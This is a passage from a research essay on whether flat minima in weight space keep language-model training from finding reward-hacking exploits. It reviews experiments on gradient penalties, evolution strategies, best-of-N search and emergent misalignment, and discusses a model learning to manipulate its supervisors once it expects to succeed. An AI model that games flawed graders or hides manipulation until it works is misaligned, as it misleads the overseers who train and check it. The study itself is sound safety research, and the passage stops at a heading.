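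### Sharpness and accuracy during training

Because of these gaps, the experiments matter more than the proof. One set used TL;DR, a task in which the model summarizes Reddit posts. The researchers used a large "gold" reward model as the true reward and trained smaller proxy reward models on its judgments. About every 200 steps, they reset the reference model in the KL penalty to the current policy, which gave training repeated chances to stabilize.

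The sharpness estimate was the largest drop in proxy return across 32 random changes to a checkpoint's weights. After each reset, the gradient grew and the reward climbed quickly. Once the reward leveled off, the gradient, the sharpness and the Bradley-Terry loss fell together.

This is the most direct evidence that flatness and proxy accuracy are correlated in a language model, but it has two weaknesses. First, the sharpness estimate partly measures the gradient. If each weight receives Gaussian noise of standard deviation s, the slope alone contributes about 2s‖∇J‖ to the largest of 32 drops, so a smaller gradient would lower the estimate even if the curvature stayed the same. Second, all three quantities depend on the time since the last reset, which could produce the correlation by itself.

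The resets improved three of the four models. A Pythia model with a billion parameters beat the reference summaries 78.1% of the time, as judged by the gold model, compared with 62.2% after training with an ordinary KL penalty. Two other models improved by 8 and 16 points, and the fourth was slightly worse (82.0% against 82.5%).

One comparison is especially useful because its two runs reach roughly the same proxy reward. Under a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy is proportional to the reference policy times exp(R/β). Repeating this k times, resetting the reference to the current policy after each round, multiplies the original policy by exp(kR/β), which is the optimum for a single run with strength β/k. Five rounds at 0.3 should therefore match one run at 0.06. After 1,200 steps the two had similar proxy rewards, but the run with resets had a much higher gold reward. So the path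 of training affected how much gold reward came with a given proxy reward. The result doesn't establish that flatness was the reason, since resets also change which policies training passes through.

### Penalizing the gradient directly

Ackermann and colleagues then dropped the KL penalty and penalized the squared size of the gradient. To do this without computing second derivatives, their method moves the weights a little way in the direction that lowers the return, computes the gradient again there, and uses the difference between the two gradients. If g₁ is the ordinary gradient and g₂ the gradient at the shifted weights, the update follows

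g₁ + (γ/ε)(g₂ − g₁),

where γ is the strength of the penalty and ε sets the size of the shift. In the math experiments γ and ε were both 0.001, so g₁ cancels and the update is simply g₂. This is essentially SAM, with a shift that grows with the gradient.

The main test used GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. In one condition, a rule checked the answer. In the other, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model was given the correct answer and scored each reply from 1 to 5. The table gives the percentage of test problems that the trained models solved correctly.

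| Training | Rule, 0.5B model | Rule, 1.5B model | Judge, 0.5B model | Judge, 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No regularization | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Gradient penalty | 56.2 | 75.7 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

With the judge and no regularization, the larger model ended up solving almost nothing, far less than it solved at the start. The KL penalty prevented this collapse, and the gradient penalty did better still. The smaller model's figures are averages of three runs, and the gap between 24.2% and 41.0% is many times the spread between runs. The paper doesn't report this spread for the larger model, so the exact size of the larger model's gap is less certain.

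The method also helped on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, where the proxy was a reward model trained on another model's preferences. For a 3-billion-parameter model, the win rate against reference replies was 44.2% without regularization, 52.8% with a KL penalty and 59.2% with the gradient penalty. In three repetitions with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the gradient penalty did better than resets when the reward model was weak, but worse when it was strong (a win rate of 40.2% against 42.4%).

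In a summarization run with a strong gradient penalty, the Bradley-Terry loss fell below its value at the start of training, which didn't happen with a KL penalty or resets. This result also fits the theory well, because the proxy seemed to be more accurate on the new policy's replies than on those it had learned from. However, the loss can also fall when the policy's replies become more varied in quality, since two replies of very different quality are easier to rank than two similar ones.

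### Other explanations for the gains

The simplest alternative explanation is that the gradient penalty keeps the model from moving far enough during training to find the exploit. The learning rates in the math experiments are evidence against this, since the gradient penalty ran at 5 × 10⁻⁶ and the other methods at 3 × 10⁻⁶. Shrinking every gradient would also make little difference with Adam. But Ackermann and colleagues don't report how far each model's weights or replies moved. On AlpacaFarm they also stopped each run early, based on its win rate during training, and in one repetition the run with the gradient penalty stopped after 8.5 minutes while the run with the KL penalty took 41. Comparing the methods after their models had moved the same distance would show whether this explanation is right.

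Part of the gain may have nothing to do with exploits. The penalty also raised accuracy when a rule rather than the judge checked the answers, so the judge's weaknesses played no role. The researchers attribute this to a milder kind of reward hacking, because the rule-based reward also gave credit for correct formatting and the unregularized models concentrated on that. On MATH, a harder set of problems, the unregularized model's accuracy on the most difficult fifth of questions peaked at 15.2% and fell to 14.3%, while the model trained with the penalty reached 16.2%. These effects could equally come from more stable optimization.

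The penalty may also work by slowing down whatever raises the reward fastest. Under plain gradient ascent with small steps, the return rises at a rate of ‖∇J‖², so penalizing this quantity penalizes rapid improvement. Many exploits improve the reward rapidly because one trick works on every prompt. Suppose there are 100 prompts, and a single parameter sets, through a sigmoid, the probability p of using a trick on all of them. At p = 0.5, the squared gradient is 0.0625. If a legitimate skill needs a separate parameter for each prompt, the squared gradient is 0.000625 when every probability is 0.5, which is a hundred times smaller. The penalty would therefore discourage the trick much more than the skill, however narrow either one is.

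This account fits the finding that the gradient grew just as the smaller model began to exploit its judge. In the two-token example, subtracting (γ/2)‖∇J‖² from the return has the same effect as finite steps but can be much stronger. This penalty multiplies the speed of learning by 1 − γJ″. With γ above about 10.4, this factor is negative over part of the range below p = 0.5, so a policy that starts with a low enough probability of using the exploit never learns it. Above p = 0.5, the penalty makes the policy learn the exploit faster. A gradient penalty can therefore keep a model from acquiring an exploit, but it won't remove one that the model already uses reliably.

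How a policy shares its weights across prompts affects reward hacking. In one experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), a policy shared across prompts went from 5% hacked solutions to 100% as conditions varied, while its accuracy fell from 93% to zero. A policy fitted to each prompt separately always hacked less than its base model. Sharing helped under some conditions and hurt under others. *Wrong the Same Way* also found that a KL penalty can be harmful, because it preserves the base model's mixture of honest and hacked solutions. In a case where training would have improved that mixture, a stronger penalty cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

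The implementation also raises doubt about the role of flatness. In theory, the second gradient requires new replies from the shifted model, but the researchers reused the old ones. On summarization, the more faithful version had a best win rate of 53.0%, compared with 58.4% for the shortcut, a gap they attribute to noisier gradients. Shifting all the weights instead of only the model's main layers also did worse, at 53.6%. With one run per setting, these gaps could be due to chance, but the results don't suggest that following the theory more closely works better.

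*Flat-RLVR* (2026) uses a similar method for a different purpose. It applies SAM to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and analyzes the effect on "distribution sharpening", another sense of "sharp", in which a model puts more and more of its probability on a few replies.

### Averaging the reward over noisy weights

*Evolution strategies* flatten the return in a more literal way. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used them to train language models with up to 8 billion parameters. At each step the algorithm

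1. makes 30 copies of the model and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every weight of each copy,
2. has each copy answer the training prompts, always choosing its most probable token, and scores the answers,
3. subtracts the average score and divides by the standard deviation, giving each copy a standardized score Zₙ, and
4. moves the original weights by α times the average of Zₙεₙ, where εₙ is the noise in copy n before scaling by σ.

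No copy needs a gradient. The weights move toward copies that did better than average and away from those that did worse. What the algorithm climbs is the average return of the noisy models, which for small σ is approximately

J(θ) + ½σ² Tr(∇²J(θ)).

At a maximum the trace is negative, so the second term penalizes average-case sharpness. The gradient penalty, by contrast, is zero at every maximum. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out that the averaged return is smooth even when the reward jumps between 0 and 1. This guarantee of smoothness is loose because it only limits the curvature to 2/σ², which is 2 million for σ = 0.001.

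To compare how evolution strategies and GRPO change a model, Qiu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to be concise. The reward was the negative difference in length between the model's answer and a short correct answer, regardless of whether the model's answer was correct. They trained the model on only two questions, what 3 + 5 is and whether penguins can fly if all birds can fly and penguins are birds, and tested it on eight similar ones.

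Models trained using GRPO with no KL penalty or a very weak one sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols. A stronger penalty prevented this. Models trained using evolution strategies never produced such strings in four runs per setting, although they had no KL penalty.

| Method | KL weight | Average reward | Drift from original model (KL) | Hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0 | 0.867 | 0.86 | Sometimes |
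| GRPO | 0.01 | 0.871 | 1.35 | Sometimes |
| GRPO | 0.0167 | 0.911 | 1.59 | No |
| GRPO | 0.0464 | 0.881 | 1.38 | No |
| Evolution, σ = 0.001 | None | 0.889 | 0.27 | No |
| Evolution, σ = 0.0015 | None | 0.919 | 0.81 | No |

The averages leave out the runs that hacked, so they don't measure how much reward the hacks earned or how far those models drifted. An online summary of the paper reported a couple of hacks under evolution strategies too, but the paper reports none.

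The exploit in this task is a poor example of a narrow optimum. The correct answer to 3 + 5 is one character long, so any one-character answer earns the full reward, including "8". Replacing one meaningless symbol with another does not lower the reward. A bias toward broad optima in behavior would therefore not be enough to explain why evolution strategies avoided the symbols.

Qiu and colleagues suggest several explanations. One is that GRPO samples every token at random, which gives it many chances to find a symbol that raises the reward, while each noisy copy answers deterministically. Another is that a hacked solution usually has few good solutions around it in weight space, so averaging over noisy weights makes it less attractive. A third is that the averaging smooths out a jagged reward, though they call this a hypothesis and say it still lacks direct evidence. The sampling explanation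 doesn't require exploits to be sharp.

### The dispute over brittle exploits

Online readers of the paper disagreed about whether this should work in general. One argued that evolution strategies only estimate the gradient of the expected reward and follow it, as policy gradients do, so they should end up with the same exploits. Another replied that this is true only when the noise is very small, and that with more noise the algorithm optimizes a smoothed return and should prefer wider basins.

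A third reader worried about lucky copies. If one copy in a thousand happens to hack the reward and earns 100 while the rest earn 1, the update will move toward that copy, but standardizing the scores limits how far. When one copy out of N earns more than the rest and the rest tie, its standardized score is √(N − 1), however much it earned. With 30 copies and α = σ/2, as in the conciseness runs, that copy moves the original weights about 9% of the way toward itself. If the exploit works only very close to the lucky copy's weights, the next 30 copies will probably miss it. If it works over a wide region, some will find it again and training will keep moving that way.

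So the outcome depends on whether exploits occupy small regions of weight space, and one commenter saw no reason why they should. The designers distinguish exploits from honest solutions but the reward function does not, so there is little reason to expect a simple property such as sensitivity to noise to separate them. The two-token example supports this. If noise in the weights changes z by a standard deviation of 1, the average reward of a confident exploit at z = 5 falls only from 0.993 to 0.989. The reward would fall even less with deterministic answers, because it changes only when the noise is large enough to change the most probable token. The same commenter proposed comparing how the reward falls around hacked and other solutions as the noise grows.

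Later work has examined the geometry of these solutions but did not test for reward hacking. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on four tasks in sequence, using either evolution strategies or GRPO. The two methods reached similar accuracy, but evolution strategies moved the weights 87 to 107 times as far. Almost all of that distance was a random walk through directions that hardly affected the task. For d weights and T steps, the expected squared distance is α²Td/N. With their settings and 4 billion weights, this predicts a distance of about 87 after the first task, which matches their measurement.

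They also tested models on the straight line between the GRPO and evolution strategies solutions. Accuracy stayed near or above what one would expect from the endpoints, so no barrier separated them. At least on these tasks, then, the two solutions are not in separate basins, one sharp and one flat. But when they moved from the original model toward GRPO's solution, accuracy rose within a very short distance and fell soon after they passed that solution, while toward the evolution strategies solution it rose slowly over a long distance.

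The wandering also affected other tasks. Training on one task with evolution strategies changed the model's answers on others more than training with GRPO did. The model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with evolution strategies and rose slightly with GRPO. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) notes that Qiu and colleagues had relied mostly on one dataset and had not thoroughly examined how the model degrades as training continues. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, argue that large movement need not cause forgetting. They found that the improvement came from a small share of the weight changes, the larger ones, and that the model mostly kept its other abilities with suitable settings.

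Results from Ba and colleagues also suggest why the two methods might differ in reward hacking. During training on GSM8K, GRPO made a small model's replies much less random, while evolution strategies hardly changed their randomness. In 15 of 18 comparisons, the GRPO-trained model was less likely than the original model to find at least one correct answer in 16 or 32 attempts. A method that doesn't concentrate probability on a few replies may be less likely to collapse onto an exploit, but this is far from certain because entropy bonuses failed in earlier experiments.

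### Flattening images and weights separately

None of these language model experiments tested flattening the reward over behaviors separately from flattening the return over weights. *Reward Sharpness Aware Fine Tuning for Diffusion Models* does this for image generators. A trained reward model scores each image, and because the score is differentiable, training can follow its gradient back through the image to the generator's weights. Small changes to an image can raise the score without improving the image, much as adversarial examples fool a classifier.

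The method replaces an image's score with the lowest score within a small step of it. The step can change either the image itself or the generator's weights, which then produce a different image. The combined method takes both kinds of step.

The two versions differ by the policy Jacobian M, which here converts weight changes into image changes. If g is the gradient of the score with respect to the image, a step of length ρ in the image can lower the score by about ρ‖g‖, while a step of the same length in the weights can lower it by about ρ‖Mᵀg‖. The image version therefore covers every change of pixels, including those the generator could hardly produce, while the weight version covers changes in proportion to how easily the weights produce them. If M is small in the direction of an exploit, an image can be on a narrow peak that only the image version detects.

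According to the paper, each version reduced reward hacking on its own, and the combination worked best. This suggests that the two kinds of flattening are not interchangeable, but we would also expect this result if both had the same effect and combining them made it stronger. Testing each version alone at a higher strength would be a useful control.

The combined method improved both the proxy and the independent measures. The results below are for one set of prompts, using a training method called AlignProp on Stable Diffusion 1.5. HPS is the score used in training, and the other two scores come from separate reward models.

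| Generator | HPS | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.069 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 | 20.21 | 0.032 |
| AlignProp with both kinds of flattening | 32.02 | 21.53 | 0.528 |

Ordinary training raised HPS but lowered PickScore, a mild form of reward hacking. With flattening, all three scores rose. The proxy score rose much more than in ordinary training, so better optimization could explain the result, but more cautious training could not. Seventeen people compared images and preferred those from the flattened method 57% to 68% of the time, though the researchers consider this group too small to be conclusive. Some of the reporting is unreliable. For another method, the ImageReward score with flattening is 0.903 in the text but 1.452 in the table.

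The paper's evidence that sharpness accompanies reward hacking concerns only images. During one training run, the sharpness of the score around the generated images correlated at −0.80 with PickScore and −0.67 with ImageReward. To first order this measure is ρ‖g‖, the slope of the reward model scaled by ρ, which doesn't involve the generator's weights. The correlation therefore supports the claim that these exploits are narrow in behavior, but it doesn't show that they are sharp in the weights. Two quantities can also correlate across checkpoints from a single run simply because both change over time.

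### When the more stable solution is the worse one

In all these experiments, the researchers hoped that flatter solutions would behave better. Work on *emergent misalignment* gives an example of a flatter solution that behaves worse. Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, can make it give harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions too. The model could have fit the training data just as well by learning to give bad advice only about medicine.

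In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) asked why models learn the general behavior instead. They trained a model to have the confined behavior by adding a KL penalty that kept its answers on other topics close to the original model's. The general solution was more efficient than the confined one, reaching a lower loss for a weight change of a given size. It was also more stable, since adding noise to the learned change raised the loss less.

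"Narrow" in that title just means confined to one topic. The comparison still bears on the optimistic argument because both solutions fit the same data, and developers would prefer the one that withstands changes to its weights less well. A preference for stable weights would push the model from bad medical advice toward bad behavior in general.

A two-weight example shows how this could happen. Suppose that u makes harmful answers more likely on every topic, v makes them more likely only on medical questions, and fitting the medical data requires 3u + v = 1. The general weight, u, has more effect per unit, perhaps because the original model already represents harmful behavior as a single concept. Either u = 1/3 or v = 1 alone would fit the data. Gradient descent on squared error, starting from zero, ends at u = 0.3 and v = 0.1, so u supplies 90% of the effect.

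The Hessian is the same at all these solutions, so ordinary sharpness can't explain the preference in this example. But scaling the noise to the size of the learned change gives the solution with v alone three times as much noise as the one with u alone, which makes the v solution look less stable. With this scaling, efficiency and stability partly measure the same thing. Neither calculation depends on whether the behavior is good or bad.

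Emergent misalignment arises here from supervised fine-tuning on harmful text, so the experiment doesn't test whether reward hacks are flat. But it undermines the assumption that the flatter of two solutions is usually the one designers intended. The coding exploits that work the same way on every task may also be flatter solutions that designers didn't intend.

### What a decisive test would compare

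A test of whether exploits are sharper than honest solutions would train hacked and honest policies from the same base model and compare them at equal proxy reward. Otherwise the policy that earns more reward can also lose more of it, as in the test of the "Nietzsche" models. *Explore or Converge?* (2026) used part of this design to compare training methods for image generators. It trained with each method until the proxy, an aesthetics score, approached 6.0, then compared the images on other measures, but it did not compare the flatness of the weights.

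The policies should also be equally confident, since a confident policy sits on a plateau whether or not it is honest. One would then add random noise of increasing size to the weights, search separately for the most damaging change of each size, and record the average proxy reward after each change. Reporting both the size of each weight change and how much it altered the replies would show whether a policy looks flat only because its replies hardly respond to its weights.

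Experimenters could control narrowness directly by having a judge give a bonus for one exact tag in one condition and for any of a thousand tags in another, then training models to exploit each equally well. If the models that depend on the exact tag lose their reward at much lower noise, narrow exploits tend to be sharp in the weights. If both groups lose it at the same rate, the link that the optimistic argument depends on is missing, at least for exploits of this kind.

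A separate experiment would test whether flattening prevents exploits. It would compare a flatness penalty with ordinary training and with a control that moves the policy equally far from its starting point, measuring true reward at equal proxy reward. If the penalty helps with the exact tag but not with the thousand tags, it protects against narrow exploits. If it helps equally with both, another mechanism is responsible, such as slowing whatever raises the reward fastest.

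## Which optimistic arguments depend on the confusion

The optimistic argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Gradient training tends to end at solutions that are not sharp.
2. Exploits are sharp.
3. So gradient training tends to miss exploits.

Replacing "sharp" with a precise term turns this into three different arguments.

| Reading | Premise 1 | Premise 2 | Extra premise |
|---|---|---|---|
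| Weights only | Training ends at flat weights | Exploits need sharp weights | None |
| Behavior only | Training ends at broad optima | Exploits are narrow | None |
| Bridged | Training ends at flat weights | Exploits are narrow | Narrow optima need sharp weights |

On the weights-only reading, premise 2 lacks support. The most direct evidence for it is the test of the "Nietzsche" models, but the models that exploited the bonus also had more reward to lose. A model that confidently uses an exploit also sits on a plateau, which counts against the premise. The premise would gain support if hacked models lost more reward under weight noise than honest models with the same proxy reward and the same confidence. Premise 1 is also weaker than it sounds, because sharpness usually rises during training until it reaches a ceiling that depends on the step size.

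On the behavior-only reading, premise 1 is the weak point. Research on flat minima doesn't measure distances between behaviors, so it can't show that training tends to find broad optima in reward over behaviors. Randomness in the model's actions does blur narrow reward peaks, but training usually reduces that randomness. A direct test would use a judge with two flaws, one that rewards a single exact tag and one that rewards any of a thousand similar tags. The starting model would have to produce both kinds of tag equally often, or it would learn the more common kind because it sampled it more.

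The broad exploit might not win this test. In a softmax policy with a separate parameter for each reply, the gradient for a reply is its probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. A single tag with a probability of 1% therefore gets a gradient a thousand times as large as each of a thousand tags that split the same 1% equally. A network could close this gap only by treating similar tags alike, so that raising the probability of one also raises the others.

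The bridged reading needs the extra premise that an optimum that is narrower in reward over behaviors is also sharper in parameter space. This premise holds for a robot with continuous actions if the policy Jacobian and the frequency of the situation are the same at the two optima being compared. For language models, someone would have to show that exploits whose close variants earn less reward also lose their own reward under smaller weight changes.

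The words "tends to" rely on two more assumptions. First, the preference for flat weights has to outweigh the extra reward that an exploit earns, but for an idealized Bayesian learner the reward quickly outweighs the preference. Second, every exploit that training can reach has to be sharp, because the argument fails if training finds even one that isn't. If training could reach 200 exploits and each had an independent 99% chance of being sharp, the chance that all were sharp would be about 13%.

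### Whether anyone makes the argument

Ackermann and colleagues come closest to relying on the confusion, since they argue explicitly that flatter minima in parameter space lead to fewer exploits. But they note that the usual results on flat minima give reason to expect similar *proxy* rewards on training prompts and new prompts, not an accurate proxy. They use their own argument to justify adding a penalty.

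*Greedy-Advantage-Aware RLHF* distinguishes the two senses but gives one reason to suspect a link, since reward hacking and sharp weights are both more common in more complex models. This is only a hint, because two things can each correlate with a third without correlating with each other. Both this essay and *Reward Sharpness Aware Fine Tuning for Diffusion Models* propose changes to training.

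None of these works concludes that ordinary training will fail to find exploits because it tends to find flat minima. The confusion looks more like a risk in informal reasoning than a documented position.

### Optimism about what networks learn

*Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* bases its optimism on how learned maps generalize from their data. A direct optimizer with enough computation can act in ways unlike its past behavior. An amortized system extends patterns in its training data, and more computation mostly helps it fit those patterns better. If the data make dangerous behavior improbable, a better fit makes the system safer. The same reasoning implies limits on what the system can do. A language model asked for a textbook on AI alignment from the year 2100 won't produce a real one, because its training data contain only speculation about such a book.

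This argument doesn't involve flat minima or require exploits to be narrow. Its weak point is that a policy in reinforcement learning generates its own data, and the proxy reward determines which behavior training reinforces. If the policy finds an exploit that earns reward, the exploit becomes one of the patterns it extends. The argument gives some reason to expect that a policy won't invent an unfamiliar exploit in a new situation, but it also implies that the policy will carry over exploits it learned in training.

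In *Quintin's Alignment Papers Roundup*, Quintin Pope (2022) reviewed 16 papers on the biases of gradient training, several of which connect this training with flat regions. Pope's intuition is that most small weight changes hardly affect behavior, especially in a flat basin. If so, the region around a solution contains many slight variations on the same behavior, probably including one that does well on new data from the same distribution.

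This is a modest claim about behavior. An exploit such as the bracket trick can generalize in this sense too. A flat loss also doesn't guarantee stable behavior. If a judge accepts any of a thousand tags, a weight change may switch the model from one tag to another without affecting the return.

Pope doesn't claim that training avoids deception or reward hacking, and explains why that would be hard to establish. Much of the roundup concerns the *neural tangent kernel*, which describes the functions that a network learns most easily from its current weights. Researchers can use it to rank functions by frequency, but ranking them by how fond of geese they would make a network is much harder. Pope thinks the main obstacle to using these learning biases in alignment is translating them into terms like deception and power-seeking.

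The roundup also suggests that brains share some of these biases, since their learning is noisy and their updates are imperfect. This could support an optimistic argument that AI systems learn values in roughly the way people do. That argument wouldn't depend on confusing weights with behavior, but it would offer little reassurance about exploits, because people also use exploits, such as cheating in exams.

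### Optimism about design

Some alignment researchers think the danger comes from designs that search for the highest-scoring plan. They imagine a mother who could raise her child to care about working hard, or to care only about how she would rate his behavior. At first, the child would behave well either way. But as the child who cares about ratings gets smarter, he notices what sways her judgment, such as her crush on his gym teacher, and starts choosing plans that exploit it. The child who cares about working hard has no reason to look for such plans.

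The underlying problem is the *optimizer's curse*. Anyone who picks the option with the highest estimated value is partly selecting for errors in the estimates, and more options make this worse. Suppose all the options are equally good and the estimates have independent Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the winner's estimate is too high by 0.85 with three options, 2.5 with a hundred and 4.9 with a million.

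The optimistic claim is that designers could avoid building such a system, because a grader used in training doesn't have to become the trained system's goal. This depends on whether training with a flawed grader produces a system whose goal is to do the work well or one whose goal is to get a high grade. It doesn't depend on flat minima, because a search over plans changes no weights. But even a system whose plans never take the grade into account can learn a trick that the grader happened to reward.

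### Optimism about the route

Another argument is that gradient training won't teach a model to manipulate its supervisors because the model would first have to do it badly. Gradient training changes the weights in small steps, so skills should develop gradually. If designers penalize clumsy manipulation heavily enough, a model that is starting to learn it gets less reward than one that doesn't try, so training pushes the model back toward not trying.

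This argument is about a valley of low reward on the way to an exploit, not the shape of the optimum in either landscape. Suppose an honest reply earns 0.5, successful manipulation earns 1, and failed manipulation earns −1. Manipulation that succeeds at rate s earns 2s − 1 on average, which beats honesty only when s is above 0.75. Below that, training discourages attempts at manipulation.

The argument assumes the model has to practice manipulation to get better at it, but it could learn to understand and persuade people through honest work, such as correcting misunderstandings about science. Once s passes 0.75, training starts to favor the attempts it used to discourage. A model that can predict its chances of success might not attempt manipulation until then, so designers would see few clumsy attempts to penalize.

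Limited exploration provides a simpler kind of protection. Suppose someone rewards a strong chess program only when it marches its king unprotected toward the enemy pawns. If the program never does this in its training games, it never receives the reward and has nothing to learn from. The protection comes from the behavior being rare, whether or not similar behaviors would also earn the reward, so sampling more games weakens it.

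A looser argument does extend a result about weights to learners in general, including people. It starts from the finding that bad local minima are uncommon in high-dimensional loss landscapes, because most points with zero gradient still have a downhill direction. It concludes that learners rarely get trapped in harmful beliefs. This argument isn't about exploits, and applied to a proxy reward it would support the pessimistic view, because little would stop training before it reached the exploits that earn the highest proxy return.

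### When the simpler solution is the wrong one

Even if training prefers solutions that leave the weights a lot of freedom, it may favor the wrong behavior. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) compares a complex solution that does what the designers meant with a simple one that takes a shortcut. When only the intended solution has the lowest possible loss, a Bayesian learner can still prefer the shortcut until it has enough data, because of the same trade-off that Elliott and colleagues derived for reward.

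Human values contain many exceptions and edge cases, which makes this trade-off worse. Suppose a shortcut ignores an exception that occurs in one of every 10,000 examples and raises the loss by 1 each time, so the average loss rises by only 0.0001. If handling the exception correctly raises the local learning coefficient by 10, the learner favors the shortcut until it has seen about 1.4 million examples. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues add that compressing a model to run on a phone or a robot could make this worse, since compression tends to trade accuracy for simplicity.

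Real networks sometimes behave like this. Pope describes an experiment in which networks learned a simple feature that classified most of the data and then memorized the exceptions, although a slightly more complex feature would have classified everything correctly. Even when Pope trained for 2.5 million steps with weight decay, the network didn't switch to the more complex feature.

But simplicity can also favor the better solution. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment in which transformers learning regression tasks first approached a general solution with a lower local learning coefficient, then moved to a more complex one that memorized the tasks. Their argument that simplicity works against alignment is a proof of concept, and it assumes that gradient training behaves roughly like Bayesian inference. A bias toward simplicity helps when the intended behavior is simpler than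 the available shortcuts, which is almost certainly not the case if the judge accepts near-empty answers.

### Picking the best of many samples

Search at inference time, while the trained model is in use, can find exploits that the model would rarely produce in a single attempt. In *best-of-N sampling*, the model writes N replies and a proxy picks the highest-scoring one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes this as a Monte Carlo search for a high-reward output under the policy, and warns that it can worsen reward hacking if the reward model is flawed.

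The model that chooses between an exploit token and a harmless one shows how large the effect can be. At z = −5, it is on a plateau where it picks the exploit 0.67% of the time. If it samples 100 tokens and the proxy keeps the best, it returns the exploit with probability

1 − (1 − 0.0067)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 49%.

The weights don't change, so it makes no difference how flat the return is around them.

Best-of-N returns any particular reply with at most N times its original probability. It can therefore find moderately rare replies, but no realistic N would make it likely to find a string of 20 random tokens with a probability of 1 in 10⁹⁴. Narrowness doesn't hinder it, because the scores of nearby replies don't affect which reply it chooses.

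An exploit found in this way can also enter the weights. Developers can fine-tune a model on its own best-of-N replies so that it produces similar ones in a single attempt. If the two-token model learned to match its selected outputs exactly, one round would move z from −5 to about −0.04. Ordinary policy gradient training would cross that plateau very slowly.

### Best-of-N in robots

In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested best-of-N on a policy that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. The policy proposed up to 75 short action sequences at a time. A verifier simulated each one and scored it for safety and progress, and the robot carried out the highest-scoring one. The researchers then introduced errors into the verifier's simulation, either by adding noise of about 10 centimeters to the predicted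 positions of objects or by making the simulated arm respond too weakly or too strongly. They also scored each chosen sequence in an accurate simulator.

The table shows the results for all 60 tasks and for some of the cases with the most reward hacking. Safe completion means finishing the task without breaking any safety constraint.

| Setting | N | Safe completion | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
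| All tasks, accurate verifier | 1 → 75 | 43.8% → 49.8% | 10.3% → 4.5% |
| All tasks, flawed verifiers | 1 → 75 | 43.8% → 47.0% | 10.3% → 9.1% |
| Hardest tasks near people, arm too responsive | 30 → 75 | 82% → 70% | 10% → 18% |
| Handing over a soda, position noise | 5 → 75 | 50% → 10% | 0% → 0% |
| Placing a banana, arm too weak | 5 → 50 | 60% → 20% | 40% → 80% |

On average, more search helped even with a flawed verifier, though less than with an accurate one. The soda and banana results come from ten attempts per setting, so their exact size is uncertain. In a frying-pan task, position noise made the predicted reward of the chosen actions rise from 0.119 to 0.196 as N increased from 5 to 75, while their accurate reward stayed near zero.

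Khattar and colleagues also tried removing every action that the verifier predicted to be unsafe. With position noise, an unsafe action still got through in 95 decisions at N = 5 and in 161 at N = 75. More candidates gave the verifier more chances to mistake an unsafe action for a safe one, and no filter based on its own predictions could catch these mistakes.

Consistent errors represent exploits better than random noise does. If an action wins only because of random noise, it would probably score lower if scored again. If a simulated arm is always too responsive, the error affects the same action in the same way every time, so a search can find actions that take advantage of it. This is closer to a judge that always rewards a particular tag. The experiment didn't measure whether the winning actions were narrow optima.

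### Why more samples can make answers worse

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat the choice as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose both groups have Gaussian scores, with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w. For large n, the top score among n draws is roughly the mean plus σ√(2 log n). If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, correct answers tend to win when n is small and wrong ones when n is large. The two top scores are about equal at

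n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)).

If the means differ by 1, the crossover depends strongly on the difference in spread:

| σ_w − σ_c | Crossover n* |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 7 |
| 0.3 | about 260 |
| 0.2 | about 270,000 |

The formula is a rough guide because it ignores the share of answers that are correct, and accuracy can peak at a different n. But it explains how a reward model can rank most pairs of answers correctly and still fail under heavy search. The search selects from the top of the score distribution, where a few wrong answers with extreme scores can outrank the correct ones.

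*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the same rise and fall for language models on GSM8K. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four possible outcomes as search gets stronger: true reward can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

### Reasoning as a form of search

A reasoning model can search without a separate judge by writing out several plans, predicting how each would score, and choosing one. It can also check its work, which makes fragile exploits easier to carry out. If the model that completes the nonsense string in 12% of attempts can recognize a mistake and start over, its chance of success within ten attempts is about 73%.

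*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* found that exploitation rose after reasoning training, which fits the idea that reasoning lets models find exploits they would otherwise miss. This result doesn't isolate the effect of search, because the same training may also have rewarded exploits directly. A clean test would hold the weights fixed and vary only how long the model can reason.

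If a model has learned to search for exploits, results on flat minima apply to the weights that carry out the search, not to each exploit it finds. The tendency to look for what a test doesn't check could persist across a broad region of weights, even if each exploit depends on one line of one test.

A network might also learn to search without writing anything down. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* describes this as possible but difficult, because current networks process each token in a fixed number of layers and search usually needs many repeated steps. Later research suggests that networks can run something like gradient descent within those layers. This is evidence against the claim that such algorithms are too hard to learn, but improving a prediction is very different from searching for plans that fool a judge. In any case, a model that reasons in text can repeat steps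 by writing more.

### How optimists can answer

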